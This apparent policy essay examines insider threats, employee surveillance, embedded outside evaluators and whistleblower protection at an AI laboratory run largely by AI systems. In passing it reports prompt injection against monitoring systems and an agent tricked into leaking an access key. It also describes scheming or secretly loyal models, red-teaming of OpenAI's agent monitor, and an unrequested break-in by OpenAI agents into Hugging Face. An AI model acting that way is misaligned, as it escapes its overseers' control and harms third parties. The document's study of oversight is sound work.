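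The two cases suggest that AI would help most where the evidence already exists and nobody has time to read it. Hanssen and Ames worked among the people whose job was to catch spies, which suggests that a rival would most like to recruit their equivalent in an AI-run laboratory, somebody who runs the monitoring system and can see who is under suspicion, change a threshold or close an alert.

The system would be an attractive target. It needs access to nearly everyone's messages and files, so an attacker who controlled it could read much of what the laboratory tries to keep in separate compartments. Its records would also list each employee's debts, quarrels and health problems, which is what someone recruiting spies wants to know. In 2015 the US government revealed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had stolen the background investigations of 21.5 million people from its personnel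 office. An attacker could also hide instructions in the records that the AI reviews, as researchers did with GitHub's Copilot Chat. RedChronos screens incoming logs for such attempts before its models process them.

### What AI companies are known to do

AI companies say little about how they watch their staff. OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how this works, relaying a report in The Information based on one unnamed person. The team gives the model a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs. The model searches company documents and employees' Slack messages and email for the same information, then lists the files or channels that contained it and who could open them. It is unclear whether this has ever identified anyone.

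Such a search is more useful when few people can see each secret, because it then returns a handful of suspects instead of thousands. It also needs a published story to start from, so it would not detect leaks to a foreign intelligence service, which would not publish what it had learned.

The other known examples also began with something that had already happened. Google looked into Linwei Ding after it noticed his uploads, and OpenAI used AI to identify a suspect after its staff found the recorder. Meta told The Verge in early 2025 that it had fired about 20 employees for leaking. OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he shared a brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers for feedback. So a system that finds leaks accurately may still catch people many of their colleagues would consider innocent.

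### Legal limits

American law gives employers wide freedom to monitor their own computers and accounts, especially if employees have agreed to it. But there are limits:

- Since 1988 federal law has barred most private companies from using lie detectors to screen staff. It exempts government employers and lets federal agencies test the staff of some national security contractors, so a laboratory that worked closely with the government might face fewer restrictions.
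- A company needs written permission before it buys an employee's credit report, which continuous vetting of finances would usually require.
- New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, and California generally requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation.
- Employers may not spy on workers who are organizing a union.

The European Union is stricter. Under its data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring and may collect only what is necessary and proportionate. Regulators seldom accept employees' consent as that basis, because employees can rarely refuse freely. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so a company could not normally let software alone dismiss someone. The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, and classifies AI that monitors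 and evaluates workers' behavior as high-risk. In Germany, elected works councils can also block monitoring technology.

European human rights law, which is separate from EU law, sets a further limit. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages to his brother and his fiancée. It found that Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him that it might read his messages.

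A laboratory could meet many of these requirements by telling staff exactly what it records and leaving decisions to people. Reading everyone's private messages and tracking their movements outside work would be much harder to justify in Europe. A company that wanted both kinds of monitoring might keep its most sensitive work in the United States.

### Whether surveillance breeds resentment

Heavy monitoring might cause some of the disloyalty it is meant to detect. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found that those under surveillance were more likely to take unapproved breaks, damage property and steal office equipment. That could be because employers watch troublesome workers more closely, so the researchers also ran an experiment with about 200 people. They told half the participants that they were under surveillance, and this half cheated more on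 a task than the rest. The researchers think people who feel watched take less responsibility for their behavior. The effect was weaker when people thought their employer treated them fairly.

In 2022 Siegel, König and Lazar combined results from 70 groups of workers and found that monitoring had a small positive correlation with harmful behavior at work (0.09) and with stress (0.11), on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It had almost no relationship with performance. These studies mostly concern ordinary jobs and petty misconduct, such as taking office supplies, which is very different from selling secrets to a foreign government.

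Unlike most employees, the people in an AI-run laboratory would earn a great deal and would know about the surveillance before they accepted the job, so many might regard it as a reasonable condition. But they would be watched far more closely than the workers in these studies, perhaps even at home. The National Research Council warned that false alarms, and the fear of them, could drive skilled people out of security organizations. In a staff of 100, everyone would probably know someone the system had wrongly flagged. The system could also trace a conversation with a journalist or a regulator as easily as one with a spy, so employees worried about the company's AI might be afraid to tell anyone outside.

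## Overseers and whistleblowers in an automated laboratory

To judge whether an AI company trains its models safely, an outsider has to see how it trains them, which is also what a rival wants to know. Suppose an AI system in an AI-run laboratory has learned to cheat on its tests. An investigator would ask to see its instructions, the behavior its training rewarded, and the versions of the model saved during training, which together would reveal much of the training method. Every overseer is therefore another possible source of leaks. But without overseers, nobody independent would notice if the AI systems, or the people who own them, were doing something dangerous.

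### Who the overseers are

Outside evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. It also argues that the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors the model. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. According to Apollo, the problem arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it.

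Automation makes inside access more important. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company might unknowingly let "scheming" AI systems, which covertly pursue their own goals, automate its research or even replace its safety researchers.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He cited the precedent of bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He admitted that Anthropic's own safety reports had a basic limit: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). OpenAI's chief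 executive, Sam Altman, promised to adopt the same arrangement, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic went first, in October, when it gave company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors to six employees of METR, the nonprofit that had studied Anthropic's research speed. They still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

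OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of organizations but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's promise. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

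The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed, calls for an external auditor and a board committee. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. The table's access entries for the last three overseers are estimates.

| Overseer | Access needed | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Internal systems, records and conversations with staff | Six METR employees have access |
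| Assessors at OpenAI | Selected models, source code, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Four organizations have signed agreements |
| External auditor under the accord | Safety records, and enough technical detail to test them | The accord doesn't say how to carry out reviews |
| Board committee under the accord | Summaries of risks and incidents, with the right to ask for more | Voluntary |
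| Annual auditor under SB 315 | Safety records and the staff responsible for them | Audits start in 2028 |

New laws may add more overseers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that American law require testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Amodei has also called for a government agency that could block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Such an agency would need technical staff.

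These teams are small, but so is the staff of an AI-run laboratory. If four organizations each sent six people, they would add 24 to the 100 people with privileged access in Dean's forecast. At his rate of 0.5% per person, the chance of at least one spy would rise from 39% to 46%. This is an upper estimate because it assumes that evaluators see as much as the researchers do, which current agreements don't allow.

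### Evaluators as a source of leaks

AI companies already fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Watching the evaluators would defeat part of their purpose, since an employee is unlikely to criticize the company to them while a colleague listens. METR has asked for private interviews with staff.

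An evaluator can also hold the secrets of several companies. METR has people inside Anthropic and is assessing OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. A rival that recruited the right person at METR might learn about all four companies.

METR limits this danger by restricting who can see what. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its output or know which company made it. New employees practice answering awkward questions and learn that saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal information, because refusing to say the same about another model then suggests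 that METR has access to it.

Two incidents in 2026 tested these defenses. In March, a METR researcher left a homemade program open to the internet. An attacker got an AI agent running there to reveal an access key, then spent three weeks using about $600,000 worth of computing on public models. The compartments seem to have worked, since the researcher had no access to sensitive material and the attacker therefore got none. In May, hackers probed METR's systems while a bug was exposing a database that contained some sensitive model output. METR (2026) believes that nobody took the output, though that was partly luck. It has since hired a security lead.

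Companies can also use secrecy to control criticism. Reuters reported that as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The investigators said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting evaluators had influenced how they wrote and edited the report.

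Money creates a similar problem. Anthropic's first named evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, evaluators say that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

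### Employees as a check on power

Employees can act as overseers too, without anyone appointing them, by refusing an order, resigning or telling somebody what is happening. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, such as soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the state. If AI systems could do those jobs, a leader would no longer need people who might refuse. The systems might be openly loyal to one person, or somebody might have trained a secret loyalty into them.

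An AI-run laboratory would make it easier to build a secretly loyal system. In an ordinary laboratory, an executive who wanted one would have to hide its loyalty from the engineers who trained and tested the model. If AI systems did the training and testing, the executive might need to deceive only a few people, or none. On this view, a laboratory that nobody can leak from is dangerous because its leaders could do almost anything without outsiders finding out.

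Grimes's model of conspiracies gives a rough idea of how much longer an abuse could stay secret with a smaller staff. The model fits whistleblowing better than spying because he based it on scandals that insiders exposed. At his highest rate of exposure, an abuse known to 2,000 employees would have an even chance of coming out within two years. If only 100 knew, reaching an even chance would take nearly 30 years. The exact figures deserve little trust, but staff cuts do reduce the number of potential whistleblowers as well as potential spies.

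Employees of AI companies have shown that they can act together. On 28 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. A copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Notebookcheck reported that the total soon passed 1,290. Less than two months later, Amodei used the letter's title for his own plan.

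Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed the letter, so it was hardly a revolt. It revealed no secrets, which shows that employees can warn the public without leaking anything. But the letter carried weight partly because so many people signed it. A laboratory with 100 people could not produce such a letter, and anyone there who signed anonymously would be much easier to identify.

Staff can also use their power to weaken oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned, and he was back within days. Whatever the merits of that dispute, the employees overruled the board responsible for overseeing him.

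AI systems might take over some of the role of human overseers and whistleblowers. A company could train them to refuse and report any request for help seizing power. But whoever controls the training could remove that behavior, so an outsider would still have to check for it.

### Regulators, the public and rivals

A leak meant as a warning can also help a rival. Someone who publishes a dangerous training method to prove that it exists gives it to every competitor. Competitors may learn something useful even from a warning without technical detail, for example that an approach they had considered too risky or expensive works.

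A spy may also claim to have acted for the public good, as Theodore Hall did half a century after he spied. An employee who believed a balance of power between two AI companies was safer than a monopoly might sincerely see spying as a public service.

Because motives are so hard to check, what someone disclosed and to whom are more useful tests.

| Recipient | What the recipient needs | Who else may benefit |
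|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Evidence of danger or lawbreaking, sometimes including methods | Anyone who hacks the regulator or recruits its staff |
| Public | Enough evidence to believe the warning, but seldom the methods | Every rival, if methods come out |
| Rival | Methods, code or model weights | Anyone to whom the rival passes them |

A researcher who wants to warn people that a model deceives its testers can show them the test results and keep the training recipe secret. Giving the recipe to a single foreign company does not warn anyone. The hard cases fall between these two, when the method itself is dangerous or a regulator has ignored a confidential report. A regulator has the best chance of dealing with a dangerous method, because it can examine the method without publishing it.

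But a regulator needs to know enough to recognize a serious report. AI Frontiers proposes that the American government require companies to disclose more about their most capable internal models and how they use and protect them. A regulator that already had this information could judge a tip faster, and the whistleblower would need to hand over less.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also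 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it an update at least once a month.

California's SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, and its whistleblower protection excludes contractors and employees who are not responsible for critical safety risks. A system administrator who discovered that an executive had secretly copied a model might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers suspected violations of law. Anonymity would also offer less protection in a small laboratory, because if only three people knew about a training run, the company would have only three suspects when someone reported it.

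Since 2016, federal trade secret law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protection does not cover telling the press, or warning officials about something dangerous but legal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill part of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell federal authorities or Congress about serious AI security weaknesses or dangers, even if no law had been broken. Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

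The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers. The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act. Whistleblowers may go public if they have reported to the authorities and the authorities don't take suitable action within three months, or six in some cases. They may do so immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. This gives authorities a reason to act, but it also means a secret could lawfully become public if they don't.

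Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their security measures at level 2, which they consider close to ordinary good practice. Such measures make sense even for a company that cares only about secrecy, because an employee who trusts an official channel has less reason to take documents to a journalist and may also use the channel to report a colleague who is behaving like a spy.

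### Oversight that reveals less

A laboratory could let overseers see what its AI systems do but not how it made them. Overseers would read records of the systems' actions, the alarms those actions set off and the company's response. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly does this by withholding the architecture of its models. Such limited access should work well for finding out whether an agent broke into another company's computers, but much less well for finding out why, because the answer may lie in how the agent was trained.

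Records of conduct can be sensitive too. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Testers can do this without learning a training recipe, but their list of weaknesses would be valuable to a thief.

Evaluators could also work in separate compartments. OpenAI has already divided its assessments by subject. Apollo will study whether models might covertly work against their developers, while another company, Goodfire, analyzes what happens inside the models. But a danger might be noticed only by someone who combined the findings, and that person would soon have privileged access. The laboratory could restrict this role to one or two people who were bound by the same rules as its own staff.

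Even if evaluators were barred from working at two companies at once, they would remember one company's secrets when they moved to another. A waiting period between assignments, like the one RAND describes for people who change compartments, would give the secrets time to go out of date. At the research speeds in Dean's forecast, a few months might be enough for most methods. Under both rules, the industry would need many more qualified evaluators, and none could compare two companies' current practices.

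Whistleblowers in a closed laboratory would need a protected way to reach someone outside. They could not safely use a company-monitored computer, and guards might keep their phones at the gate. But any channel that the company's security staff cannot read could also carry stolen secrets. A regulator could avoid this by keeping an official on site, in a room where employees could speak unrecorded and show documents that never left the building. A spy would have to recruit the official to steal secrets through the room, which would make the official one of the most attractive targets in the laboratory.

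A single official would also be little help if the government were involved in the abuse. Davidson and colleagues worry about abuse by heads of state as well as company executives, and a laboratory secure enough to stop foreign spies would probably depend heavily on its own government. Employees might then need a second official to approach, such as one who answered to the legislature or a court. Two officials would be harder to silence than one, but adding the second would also give a rival another person to recruit.
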